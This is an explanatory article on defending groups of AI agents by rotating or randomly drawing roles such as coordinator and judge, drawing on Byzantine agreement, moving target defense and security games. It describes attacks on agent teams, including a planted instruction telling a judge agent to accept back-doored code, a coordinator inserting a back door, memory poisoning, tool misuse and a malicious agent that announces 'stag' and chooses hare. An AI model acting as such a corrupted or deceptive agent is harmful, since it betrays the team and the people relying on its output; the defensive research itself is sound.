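# Random and rotating assignment of roles and neighbors as a defense in groups of AI agents

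## Roles, networks and attackers in groups of agents

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that exchange messages while they work on a shared task. In most current systems, each agent is a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Ten copies of the same model therefore count as ten agents, provided they can send each other messages or change files that the others read.

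Groups of agents usually have central positions, which are roles or places in the network that give one agent more influence over the outcome than most others have. An agent in such a position may hand out the work, decide whether the result is good enough or speak first. These positions are the natural targets for an attacker who can take over only one or two agents. One family of defenses keeps changing which agents hold them, by rotating the leader, drawing judges by lot or reshuffling who talks to whom. Ancient Athens filled public offices by lot, and some blockchains randomly choose who adds the next block of transactions.

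The builders of two large agent teams chose to have central positions rather than make all agents equal. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the software company Cursor began with agents of equal status, which avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided them into planners, workers and a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) likened this arrangement to a software team. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a team at the AI company Anthropic, with one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and a grader checked whatever the agents submitted to the shared code. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents still have trouble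 when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

### A team of ten

A much smaller team might have ten agents that maintain the software of an online shop. Agent 1 is the coordinator, agents 2 to 9 are workers, and agent 10 is the judge. When a request for a new payment method comes in, the coordinator splits the job into eight parts and sends one to each worker. The workers write their code and send it back, and the coordinator merges the eight pieces into one version. The judge reads that version and either accepts it for release or rejects it and returns it to the coordinator with reasons.

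A worker can spoil only its own eighth of the job, but the coordinator can spoil all of it, since it decides what each worker learns about the task and can drop, reword or add code during the merge. The coordinator can write a back door into the payment code without help, but it cannot deploy the code. The judge cannot write code, but it can approve a back door that another agent has planted, and it can block sound work for as long as it keeps the role.

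This separation offers some protection even when agents keep the same positions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts in which one component can reject changes but not write them, and another can write changes but not apply them, so a single compromised component cannot complete a corrupt change alone. In that system, the language model that reviews changes only advises, and mechanical checks make the decision. The shop team has no such checks, so its protection against a corrupted coordinator depends entirely on how well the judge detects back doors. An attacker who holds both the coordinator and judge positions has full control of the team.

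A role is a function, separate from the agent that performs it, and the defense depends on this separation. *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method for debates among language models, formalizes it. A role graph fixes which roles read the messages of which other roles. An assignment π places an agent π(u) in each role u. If the graph has an arrow from role u to role v, agent π(v) reads what agent π(u) writes. In the shop team, π(coordinator) is agent 1 and π(judge) is agent 10. If the two agents swap roles, agent 10 coordinates and agent 1 judges, but the pattern of messages between roles stays the same. Ten agents can fill these two roles in 90 ways. An agent's tenure is the time it keeps a role before passing it on.

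### Stars, rings and full connection

The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the group's topology. The shop team is a star: the coordinator sits at the hub, and each of the other nine agents has a link to the hub and to nobody else. Everything that one worker learns about another's code has passed through the coordinator, and so has everything the judge reads. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) expresses this in a simple model of how beliefs change in a group. In a star, an outer agent updates its belief by the rule

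new belief = γ·s + (1 − γ)·[α·b + (1 − α)·h],

where s is the view the agent started with, b is its current belief, h is the hub's current belief, γ is the agent's stubbornness, and α is the weight on its own belief against the hub's. The other outer agents do not appear in the formula. Their views count only so far as they have moved h.

In a ring, each agent has links to two neighbors. Ten agents need ten links, one more than in the star, but a message from agent 1 takes five steps to reach agent 6, and every agent on the way can alter it. A ring can still have a central position, even though all agents have the same number of links, because one agent may have to announce the result. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which compares topologies in groups of five agents, a designated agent makes the final decision in both the ring and the star.

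In a fully connected group, every agent has a direct link to every other, so ten agents need 45 links. If every agent sends one message along each of its links in a round, the group sends 90 messages, compared with 18 in the star, and each agent has nine to read. In the same paper, fully connected groups decide by majority vote, so they have neither a hub nor a final decider.

### What can move, and how

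The simplest thing a group can reassign is a role held by one agent, such as leader or judge. A group can also give a job to a committee and change who sits on it. If three of the ten agents judge the shop's code by majority vote and the coordinator can't be one of them, there are 84 possible committees. A group can also keep the roles fixed and change who talks to whom. Ten agents can form a ring in 181,440 different ways, and switching from one to another gives at least some agents new neighbors.

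Each of these can change on a fixed schedule or by random draw, and a draw can be public or secret. For an attacker, the difference between these methods is lead time, which is how far in advance the attacker can learn which agent will take up a role.

Fixed rotation assigns roles in the order of a list. In a group of ten, agent 1 coordinates round 1, agent 2 coordinates round 2, and agent 1 coordinates again in round 11. Every agent gets the same tenure, and the group needs no source of random numbers. But anyone who has the list can work out in advance that agent 7 will coordinate round 57, so an attacker with the list has as much lead time as they want.

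With a public random draw, nobody can know who the next coordinator is until the draw takes place, when everyone finds out. The lead time between the draw and the start of the job can be long enough for an attack. In Ethereum, a large blockchain, participants called validators vote on new blocks and take turns proposing them. *EIP-7441*, a proposal to change how proposers are selected, describes a draw that publicly names the next 32 at once, which would let an attacker knock them offline one by one. The attacker would need their network addresses, and *Secret leader election*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, confirms that outsiders can match upcoming proposers to addresses.

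A secret random draw closes the gap. *Single Secret Leader Election* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) defines such a draw for a single leader. It picks exactly one participant at random, and only that participant learns that it won, which it can later prove to the others. In the shop team, agent 6 might learn privately that it judges this round. The coordinator would not know which agent is the judge, so it would have to send the merged code to everyone. Agent 6 would reveal its role only when it published the verdict with the proof. This method suits a role that acts once. It protects a coordinator that hands out tasks less well, because the coordinator reveals its role with its first message and the others need it for the rest of the round.

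A group can also reassign roles based on how its agents behave. PEAR reassigns roles in each round of debate, partly at random, but favors arrangements that score well on the agents' answers, stated confidence and past influence. An agent that understands the scoring could try to manipulate it.

### Who attacks

*SoK* classifies attackers by their access to the system. They may control outside content or services, be authorized users, control a member agent, or control shared infrastructure such as the message router. For defenses that move roles between agents, it matters more whether the attacker gets in before or after the group assigns the roles.

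An outside attacker first sees who holds a role and then tries to corrupt or disable that agent. Suppose the shop's project log lists agent 10 as the judge. The attacker plants a sentence in a document that agent 10 will consult, instructing it to accept any code that carries a certain comment, or floods agent 10 with requests until it cannot answer. An attacker without such a log may still find the target. *Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who does not know the topology but has obtained the messages between the agents. The attacker tries to reconstruct who talks to whom from the content and order of the messages, and can then target the critical agents.

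An insider is an agent that is already malicious or corrupted when the group assigns roles. For example, Agent 4 may run on a model that somebody tampered with before the team existed. It doesn't need to find out who the judge is. If roles are fixed, it remains a worker with an eighth of the job, but if they rotate, it will eventually become the judge.

An adaptive adversary chooses which agents to corrupt while the work is under way, using what it has observed. It might take over worker 3, learn from that agent's messages that agent 1 coordinates, take over agent 1, and find the judge from there. Theorists usually give such an adversary a budget of f agents. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (2020) points out that if this budget exceeds the size of a randomly drawn committee, the adversary can wait for the draw and corrupt every member. A static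 adversary must pick its agents before the work starts, so it amounts to a set of insiders.

*The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists several grades of adaptive adversary, which differ in how quickly they can take control of an agent. A delayed adaptive adversary must wait a set time between choosing an agent and controlling it. A weakly adaptive one gains control only after the agent has sent its messages for the round. A fully adaptive adversary gains control at once, and a strongly adaptive one can also erase messages that the agent has sent but nobody has yet received. If taking control requires two rounds, the adversary cannot control a judge who serves for only one round, unless the team announces the judge's name early.

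An adversary gains from watching the group only if it learns something it could not have predicted. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, note that static and adaptive adversaries are equally strong against a protocol without randomness, because the starting state determines the whole run. A published rotation list has this weakness for roles, since an attacker can pick its targets from the list before the first round. Random assignment does not protect against an attacker who controls the component that makes the draw.

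### Agreement among agents that may lie

Computer scientists have studied groups with unreliable members for more than four decades, mostly through the problem of Byzantine agreement, in which n agents must settle on one value although up to f of them may misbehave in any way. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger while some of them are traitors. All honest agents must end with the same value, and if they all started with the same value, they must end with that one. Standard protocols need n to be at least 3f + 1. Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor, because a lieutenant whose commander orders an attack, and whose fellow lieutenant reports an order to retreat, cannot tell which of the two is lying. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence (Castro and Liskov)*,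 a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, derives the same bound by counting. The group can wait for only n − f replies, because f agents may never answer. However, the silent agents may be honest but slow, so f of the replies that did arrive may be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f. Ten agents can therefore tolerate three traitors, since at least four of the seven replies are honest. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit in the generals' story, but that story assumes that every message arrives and that a missing one can be detected.

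A Byzantine agent is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding, and researchers now use the term for language models too. The 3f + 1 bound applies to protocols in which agents check each other's reports and no single agent makes the final decision. It does not carry over directly to the shop team, where one corrupted coordinator can do more harm than three corrupted workers. The position of Byzantine agents also matters in sparser networks. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine agents in any one agent's neighborhood, and designs the topology so that honest agents stay connected after each has filtered out suspect messages. Even when agents agree, they can be wrong, since ten copies of one model may share a blind spot and all miss the same back door.

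Reassigning central positions is meant to make the outcome depend more on how many agents an attacker controls and less on which ones. The questions are whether unpredictability limits an attacker who would otherwise target a fixed position, and what the group loses by reassigning roles. A new coordinator has to learn what the old one knew, and random assignment ignores ability, whereas Cursor, according to Lin, now picks the best model for each role.

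## How much influence a position gives

Moving a central position from agent to agent protects a group only if the agent that holds it can influence the outcome. If every position carried the same influence, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing its target carefully, and the moves would burden the group for no benefit. Researchers have measured how much influence an agent gets from its turn in the speaking order and, less thoroughly, from its place in the network.

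### Speaking first

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied debates among three agents, two running a weaker model and one running a stronger model. The agents took turns in a fixed order for four rounds. Each read everything written so far before it answered, so only the first speaker's first answer was independent. A majority of the last-round answers decided the result. The researchers formed ten pairs of weak and strong models from seven models by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Every team answered the same 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks twice, once with the strong agent speaking first and once with it last.

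To measure influence, the researchers also put every question to each model alone. On about 45% of the questions, the strong and weak models disagreed beforehand and the debate ended on one of their two answers. The strong agent won 79.84% of these disagreements when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. The models, questions and rules were the same in both cases, so the order accounts for the difference of 21 percentage points. The weak agents' share of wins doubled, from about 20% to 41%, when they spoke before the strong one. However, they were two of the three voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a single weak agent would gain by speaking first.

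Accuracy changed much less than influence. The teams answered 68.78% of questions correctly with the strong agent first and 66.43% with it last, both above the 62.32% that the strong models achieved alone. The order changed the winner on roughly one question in ten, and on some of those the weak agents were right or both sides were wrong. But an attacker usually cares about one particular decision, so the 21-point shift in influence matters more to them than the two-point shift in average accuracy.

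The advantage of speaking first was larger when the models were closer in ability. The strong agent's gain from speaking first fell by 0.39 points for each extra percentage point between the models' solo accuracies. If this trend held for equal models, such as copies of one model, the gain would be about 29 points, but no team in the experiment had equal models.

Xu and colleagues also tried to offset the effect of speaking order by telling the strong agent, which spoke last, to challenge the others and resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. Its share of wins rose by 9.55 points, a little under half of what it had lost by speaking last. When they gave the same instruction to the two weak agents, which spoke first, the weak side's share rose by 4.84 points and accuracy fell by 2.42 points. None of these agents was trying to mislead the others. A malicious agent has no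 reason to concede, so it could gain influence from both its stubbornness and its position.

The first speaker's advantage does not always last. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, staged debates on American politics among a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent, and tried all six speaking orders. Early statements by all three agents leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, the closing remarks were much the same whichever agent had opened. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, however, the effect was still present in the fourth and last round, when the votes counted. The political debates were longer, but they also had no correct answers, gave each agent a persona to maintain and included no malicious agent, so it isn't clear that extra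 rounds alone would remove the advantage.

### Being last on the list

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, used a debate protocol in which all agents answer at the same time. Each agent then receives a list of the others' answers and revises its own. Answers near the end of the list had more influence, whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers showed this by sorting the list so that agents with the correct answer came last. With ten agents and one round of revision, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, rose from 41.2% to 64.0% on a test of logical deduction. GPT-4o-mini, which was more accurate to begin with, rose from 87.2% to 90.4%, and Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. This sorting requires knowing the answers, so it can't be used in real debates. As a practical substitute, the researchers gave the last place to the agent whose answer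 agreed most with the others', which raised accuracy by at most 9.6 points with ten agents. An attacker with several agents could try to win that place by having them all give the same answer.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues started with 40 agents that held the correct answer and added agents with wrong answers at the end of the list. Adding 20, a third of the enlarged group, was enough to move accuracy by half. The result comes from three questions and two small models, and the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes the models had made, not deliberate lies.

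The most influential position differs between the two protocols because agents have read different things when they first commit to an answer. In a debate by turns, the other agents read the opening answer before they write anything, and everything they write responds to it, so changing the order changes the conversation. In a simultaneous debate, every agent already has an answer before it sees the list of answers, and a different order only rearranges the same text. If three judges in the shop team review code one after another, the first turn most needs protection. If they all judge at once and then compare verdicts, the end of the list matters more, and so does the component that compiles the list. That component could give each judge a different order, so that no agent comes last for everyone.

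Zhang and colleagues also compared a fixed order with a random one, which is close to a direct test of random assignment. Over 20 repetitions they found no significant difference in accuracy. As they point out, a fixed order is simply one of the orders that a random draw could produce. Agreement did change. They measured it by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i. If all ten agents agree, H is 0, and if they split eight, one and one, H is 0.92. Entropy was higher under random order, so the agents ended further from agreement. This would matter in a group that acts only when a large majority agrees. Since nobody attacked these debates, the comparison measures part of the cost of random order and none of its protection.

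### Hubs

Some studies of networks do include attackers. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for malicious agents and, as a baseline, reports attacks on groups with no defense. Each group had three compromised agents and was connected as a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. The attacks planted instructions in an agent's prompt, misused its tools or put false material in its memory. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after three rounds of messages.

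| Attack and test | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, common-sense questions | 42.33 | 33.00 | 50.33 | 42.00 |
| Planted instructions, academic questions | 38.33 | 32.00 | 39.00 | 41.00 |
| Planted instructions, school mathematics | 9.83 | 10.20 | 12.89 | 14.48 |
| Misused tools | 48.00 | 45.05 | 43.57 | 39.78 |
| False memory, PoisonRAG test | 22.33 | 18.00 | 26.00 | 24.67 |
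| False memory, common-sense questions | 26.67 | 21.33 | 27.00 | 24.00 |

The star was the most vulnerable topology in three of the six settings, by margins ranging from a third of a point to eight points over the next-worst topology. Against tool misuse, it did better than the chain and the tree. The kind of attack and task mattered more than the topology. For example, planted instructions rarely worked on school mathematics in any network. Miao and colleagues compared whole networks and did not separate cases where an attacker held the hub from cases where it held only outer positions, so their results do not show how much more damage a corrupted coordinator does than a corrupted worker.

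*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) compares placing a malicious agent at the hub of a star network with placing it at an outer position. Four agents, each running on a different model, played a stag hunt. In each round, every agent sent a one-word message and then chose stag or hare. Stag earned 10 points if all four agents chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always earned 3. The malicious agent announced "stag" every time and then chose hare. Because the group could never succeed, the researchers counted how often the three honest agents still chose stag. Over 20 five-round games per arrangement, honest agents chose stag 13.3% of the time when the malicious agent was the hub and 27.7% when it was an outer agent. The figure was 50% when everyone could read everyone's messages.

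A malicious hub thus reduced cooperation by 14 percentage points more than a malicious outer agent did. The larger drop from 50% may be due more to the star itself, since agents chose stag only 24% of the time in a star with no malicious agent, whose members knew that their view was restricted. The drop in cooperation did not lower the honest agents' scores, because choosing stag always earned them nothing in this game. They averaged 2.6 points a round with the malicious hub and 2.2 with the honest one. But they became less willing to cooperate, which would hurt a group that could still succeed.

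*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the stag hunt, provides less evidence about position. The agents spoke one after another in a fixed order, and the researchers picked the corrupted agents at random and kept the same ones for the whole game. The simulator reversed these agents' choices, both in the record that the others read and in the scoring, but gave them no malicious instructions. In groups of five that needed three agents to choose stag, success fell from 97% with one corrupted agent to 12% with four. Most of this drop came from reversing choices in the scoring, since the agents' original choices would still have succeeded 78% of the time with four corrupted.

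Liu and colleagues also found that honest agents were more likely to choose stag when more of the earlier reports were for stag, as one would expect if early speakers have influence. But the speaking order was fixed, so the study could not separate the effect of an agent's position from other differences between the agents' turns. Of the studies described here, only the one by El Mir and colleagues moved a malicious agent between the hub and an outer position in the same kind of network, using a small game with 20 runs per placement.

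### Finding the hub, and hiding it

To exploit a hub, an attacker must first find it. An attacker who corrupts one agent in the shop team at random gets the coordinator one time in ten, but with a map of the network they can pick it every time. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who can only send requests and read the final answers. This outsider can get the system to include some of its intermediate work in those answers, then use it to estimate which agents are linked, because an agent's output usually reflects what it has read. The outsider then looks for agents that receive messages from many others, or that lie on many of the shortest paths between others.

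A group can make such a map outdated by reassigning places in the network every round. It can also keep the network fixed but hide it, as two methods published in autumn 2026 do with decoys.

MIRAGE, the method of He and colleagues, runs the task on the real network but gives outsiders evidence of a phantom one. The phantom has the same agents with different links, and the defender sets how different it must be, using the measure

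ρ = 1 − (links in both networks) / (links in either network).

If the real and phantom networks have nine links each and share three, there are 15 distinct links and ρ is 1 − 3/15, or 0.8. MIRAGE then adds text that suggests the phantom links. It also paraphrases the agents' work to weaken traces of the real links that the phantom lacks. The agents see none of these changes while they work, and accuracy on the tasks changed little.

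He and colleagues measured the attack by the chance that it ranks a real link above a nonexistent one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of networks and four benchmarks, the attack scored between 0.64 and 0.68 against MIRAGE, which is still better than guessing. It scored between 0.70 and 0.81 against two simpler defenses, one that used protective instructions and one that marked off the user's input.

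MIRAGE works only if the attacker never sees the original messages. *Illusion* instead assumes that the messages have already leaked, so it puts the decoys into the system itself. Some agents send extra messages along false links, and the receiving agents read them. The defender writes the templates for these messages in advance and keeps only the false links that leave the group's answers nearly unchanged.

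The researchers scored the attacks by F1, which combines the share of guessed links that are real with the share of real links found, and equals 1 for a perfect map. Decoys lowered the strongest attack's score from over 0.87 to 0.62. When the attacker tried to filter out suspicious messages first, the score fell further to about 0.5, because the filters also discarded many genuine messages. Three false links added about 1,000 tokens. Task accuracy stayed about the same in most settings, but the tests could not rule out a loss of more than five points on hard science questions when the agents were connected in a star.

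Both studies measured how well an attacker can reconstruct the links, which is not the same as finding the hub. Suppose the shop team adds three false links between workers. The coordinator still has nine links, and no other agent can have more than four, so an attacker with an inaccurate map could still identify it as the hub. MIRAGE might conceal the hub better, since a phantom network can hide real links as well as add false ones. Neither study tested whether concealment made a later attack on a central agent less successful.

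Hiding the network from the agents may also help them cooperate. In the stag hunt of El Mir and colleagues, with no malicious agent present, agents in a ring chose stag 35% of the time when they knew they could see only their neighbors' messages. They chose stag every time when the same restriction applied without their knowledge, although the instructions in those runs also left out the number of players. Concealment gives much weaker protection against an insider, who already knows which agents write to it and what they ask for. If the network never changes, a leaked map also stays accurate for as long as the group works.

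## When unpredictability reduces an attacker's chances

A leaked map of a group is less useful to an attacker if the agents change places before the attack arrives. How much less useful depends on whether the attacker can learn the new arrangement, how long it needs to corrupt an agent, and whether it already controls one in the group. Simple arithmetic on hypothetical teams explains most of the logic. The measurements come mainly from computer networks, where engineers have tried the same defense for longer.

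### Guessing who leads

In an idealized group of n agents, all equally able and equally hard to corrupt, one agent leads each round. An outside attacker who can corrupt k agents wins the round if the leader is among them. If the same agent always leads and the attacker knows which one, the attacker can win every round by corrupting that agent. If the group draws its leader at random and keeps the result secret until the round is over, the attacker wins with probability k/n, whichever agents it targets. In a group of ten, an attacker who corrupts one agent wins 10% of the time, and one who corrupts three wins 30% of the time. Adding agents helps only if k doesn't grow as fast as n, since an attacker who can corrupt a third of any group wins a third of the time.

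A public fixed rotation does not reduce the attacker's chances, since the attacker can look up the leader of any round in advance and win that round with probability 1. The rotation does make controlling every round harder, because the attacker would need all ten agents, but many attackers need only one round.

Computer security researchers call these methods moving target defense. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) traces the formal statement of the idea to 2009 and describes any such defense by what changes, which values it can take and how the next value is chosen, and how often it changes. In a group of agents, what changes is who holds a role. The possible values are the agents in the pool, a draw picks the next one, and the length of a term determines how often the role changes hands. The most widespread example of moving target defense is address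 space layout randomization, which loads parts of a program at random places in memory so that an attack that relies on a known address fails.

*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) sets three conditions for a defense of this kind. The moves must be unpredictable, come at the right time, and cover everything an attacker could use instead. The paper measures unpredictability by the chance of a correct guess, which is 1/n for n equally likely places and matches the k/n result with a single corruption. Coverage was incomplete on Linux, for example, where many programs moved their libraries around in memory but left their own main code at a fixed address, and that code was enough to build an attack from. The shop team would have the same gap if it drew a new coordinator every round but sent all messages through one permanent router that could alter them.

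Hobson and colleagues also point out that moving several things together adds no more unpredictability than moving one. Linux placed its libraries at one of 2²⁸ positions but kept the distances between them constant, so anyone who located one library could locate them all. Suppose the shop team rotates down a list from a random starting point, and the judge is always the agent after the coordinator. An attacker who corrupts two neighbors on the list would then control both roles one time in ten. If the team drew the two roles separately, an attacker who corrupts two agents would control both roles one time in 45, because two of the 90 possible assignments give those agents both roles.

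Redrawing a hidden leader at most doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs to find it by pure guessing. Suppose an attacker tests the ten agents one at a time, and a failed attempt leaves no trace. If the leader is permanent, the attacker can rule out each agent it tests and finds the leader after 5.5 attempts on average. If the team redraws after every attempt, the attacker can't rule anyone out, and the average rises to ten. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, give the same limit for guessing memory addresses. Redrawing helps much more when an attacker has to assemble its knowledge piece by piece, because each draw makes the earlier pieces useless. They modeled an attacker who guesses a four-byte key one byte at a time and is sure to finish within 1,024 attempts if the key never changes. Changing the key after every fourth attempt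 instead of every hundredth cut the attacker's chances by several orders of magnitude.

Evans and colleagues found no benefit against attacks that don't depend on what the defense changes. This is a serious limit for language models, since an attacker can often target a role rather than a particular agent. If a planted instruction to accept certain code is in a document that every judge must read, it reaches whoever holds the role. A message addressed to "the judge" does the same if the system forwards it to the current one. Evans and colleagues call this second type a deputy attack, because the defender's own system directs the attack to its target. The k/n figure applies only to attackers who must pick particular agents.

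It also assumes that the draw stays secret, but a leader's behavior can reveal it. He and colleagues studied inference attacks that use the traces agents leave in each other's output, and a coordinator leaves traces in every agent's output. *Illusion* tested its decoy messages only in networks with fixed links, so it is unknown how well they would hide a role that moves between agents.

### Outrunning the attack

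A group that cannot keep its leader secret can still replace it quickly. The attacker's time starts when it can first learn who will hold the role, and it ends when that agent hands the role over. It therefore has the lead time plus the tenure, and the defense works only if

c > ℓ + t,

where c is the time needed to corrupt an agent, ℓ is the lead time and t is the tenure. If the shop team announces its judge two minutes before a five-minute review, an attacker who needs eight minutes is a minute late. One who needs six gets control for the last minute, which is probably when the verdict comes out. If the harm itself takes time, the group has some slack, because the attacker must fit both the corruption and the harm into ℓ + t.

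Under this condition, shortening the turns in a published rotation does little against a patient outsider, because the list makes the lead time ℓ as long as the attacker likes and no cut in the turn length t can make up for that. A secret draw shortens ℓ. If a judge reveals its role only when it gives its verdict and then steps down, the attacker has no time to act.

Hobson and colleagues considered bad timing the greatest flaw in the moving target defenses they had seen. Designers tended to move things on a timer without asking how long an attack takes, and even a fast timer fails if the attack finishes before the next move. Defenders rarely know how long an attack takes, and they can't measure it when the attacker only watches.

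Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026), in *MTD-Playground*, put the timing into a formula. They built a small imitation of a company network, in which software redrew the paths between machines every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. An attacker had to scan the network and then use what it found before the next change. If the interval is T and scanning and exploiting together take c, the chance that the scan is still valid is

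max(0, (T − c)/T).

If an attacker has to do this twice, the chance of success is squared. For the researchers' three types of attack, the success rate was 4% to 20% when paths changed every 10 seconds and 54% to 73% when they changed every 30 seconds. The formula gives exactly these figures when c is six to eight seconds, so they are better read as the model's predictions than as a count of break-ins. The researchers did time the theft of data, which took about 2.5 seconds on the static network and 13 to 15 seconds when paths changed every 10 seconds.

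The formula also slightly overstates the defender's protection, because it applies only to an attacker who starts at a random moment between two changes. An attacker who notices each change could start right after it and would then succeed whenever c is shorter than T. In a group of agents, handovers are usually easy to notice because the new coordinator has to introduce itself to the others.

DeLoach, Ou and colleagues (2014), in *Model-driven, Moving-Target Defense for Enterprise Network Security*, simulated something closer to a team with roles. Five services ran on separate virtual machines, and an attacker had to go through two of them to reach a database. Each step took 100 units of time and, if nothing disturbed it, worked with a probability of 60%, 60% and 40% in turn. At regular intervals the defender picked one service at random and moved it to a fresh machine with a new address.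 Out of 1,000 steps, this is how many times the attacker captured the database:

| Interval between moves | Captures |
|---|---|
| No moves | 183 |
| 200 | 123 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 50 | 27 |
| 20 | 0 |

Moving at half the speed of the attack still prevented a third of the captures, because the attacker needed several steps in a row to succeed and any of them could fail. But each move also wiped the machine, which removed any attacker already inside, so the simulation can't separate the effect of moving from the effect of wiping.

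Moving a defense slowly can be worse than leaving it in place. *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (2020) simulated a network in which the defender relocated its intrusion detectors. Frequent relocation lowered the attacker's success rate, but relocating once every five seconds raised it above the rate for detectors that never moved, because the move removed a detector from the attacker's path. The result depended on where the attacker and detectors started. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, likewise found settings in their mathematical models that left the protected resource less secure. Moving fast also has drawbacks. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address* notes that frequent changes of network address slow down legitimate users, and concludes that they are worthwhile only against an attacker who scans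 many machines. In groups of agents, rotating the coordinator often enough to be safe may leave each one too little time to learn the job.

### When some leaders are more dangerous than others

The k/n result assumes that all agents are equal. In practice, one agent may have access to customers' payment details, so corrupting it does more damage. Suppose three agents can lead, and the group loses 10 if agent 1 leads while corrupted and 5 if agent 2 or agent 3 does. The attacker knows the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that each agent is drawn as leader, but must choose one agent to corrupt before learning which agent was drawn. This is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the group's loss.

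Attacking agent 1 gains 10p₁ on average, and attacking agents 2 or 3 gains 5p₂ or 5p₃. The attacker will choose the largest of these, so the group should minimize the largest by making all three equal. This gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and an expected loss of 2. Under a uniform draw, the attacker would target agent 1 and gain 3.33 on average. If the group always appointed agent 2, the attacker would gain 5. Agent 1 should therefore still lead sometimes, even though attacking it can do the most damage, because its turns reduce the expected gain from attacking the other two.

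The group can't get below 2 in this game. An attacker who picks its own target at random with the same probabilities gains 2 on average whoever leads. For any number of agents whose corruption costs v₁, v₂ and so on, the best probability for agent i is

pᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / Σ(1/vⱼ),

and the expected loss is 1/Σ(1/vⱼ). With n agents that each cost v, this comes to v/n, the old result for one corruption. The formula takes no account of how well each agent leads. If agent 1 is also much the best coordinator, the group may sensibly accept a loss above 2 to have it lead more often.

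A large literature on security games studies a similar problem, except that usually the guards move, the targets stay where they are, and the attacker wants to strike where there is no guard. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the standard model, in which the defender commits to a randomized plan and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used programs based on this model, and *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (2023) lists the port of Boston as another user. The defender randomizes because sophisticated attackers can learn a regular patrol route, just as they can learn fixed assignments in a group of agents.

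These models assume a well-informed attacker. In *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015), the attacker knows the defender's strategy and watches every move, but can't predict the next random choice. A group of agents could therefore publish the odds of its draw without harm, as long as nobody learns the outcome early. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* shows that in many of these games, the best plan against an attacker who has studied the odds is also a best plan against one who hasn't, so the defender doesn't need to know which it faces. This doesn't hold in general when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as it could in a group where it can corrupt more than one agent.

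*Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies how defenders should plan for a partial leak of the outcome. In the three-agent example, suppose the attacker can always find out whether agent 1 is leading, perhaps because only agent 1 ever opens the payment database. If agent 1 is leading, the attacker corrupts it and gains 10. If not, the attacker guesses between the other two and gains 2.5 on average. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the group's expected loss is 4, which is twice the loss without the leak and worse than a uniform draw that nobody could see. The group now does best to stop using agent 1 as leader and choose between the other two with equal probability, which reduces the expected loss to 2.5.

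If a group always picks the most suitable agent, an attacker can predict the choice without any leaked information. DeLoach and colleagues warn that a system which always looks for the best arrangement tends to produce the same one repeatedly, and they recommend choosing among arrangements that are nearly as good but differ from each other. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) takes this approach for power grids, where operators alter the electrical properties of lines to expose false data. Several alterations often work about equally well under the same conditions, so the operator can vary them to give an adaptive attacker less repetition to learn from.

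### An insider only has to wait

None of this arithmetic applies to an insider, which doesn't have to guess who will lead.

Suppose one of the ten agents in the shop team is bad, nobody knows which, and the team has 21 rounds of work. If the team draws one permanent leader, the bad agent has a 1/10 chance of leading all 21 rounds and otherwise leads none. If the team draws a new leader each round, the bad agent leads 2.1 rounds on average. Its expected share is a tenth of the rounds either way, and redrawing changes only how that share is distributed.

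| How the team chooses its leader | Average rounds led by the insider | Leads at least once | Leads a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw, permanent leader | 2.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Rotation down a randomly ordered list | 2.1 | 100% | 0% |
| New random draw every round | 2.1 | 89% | 0.00014% |
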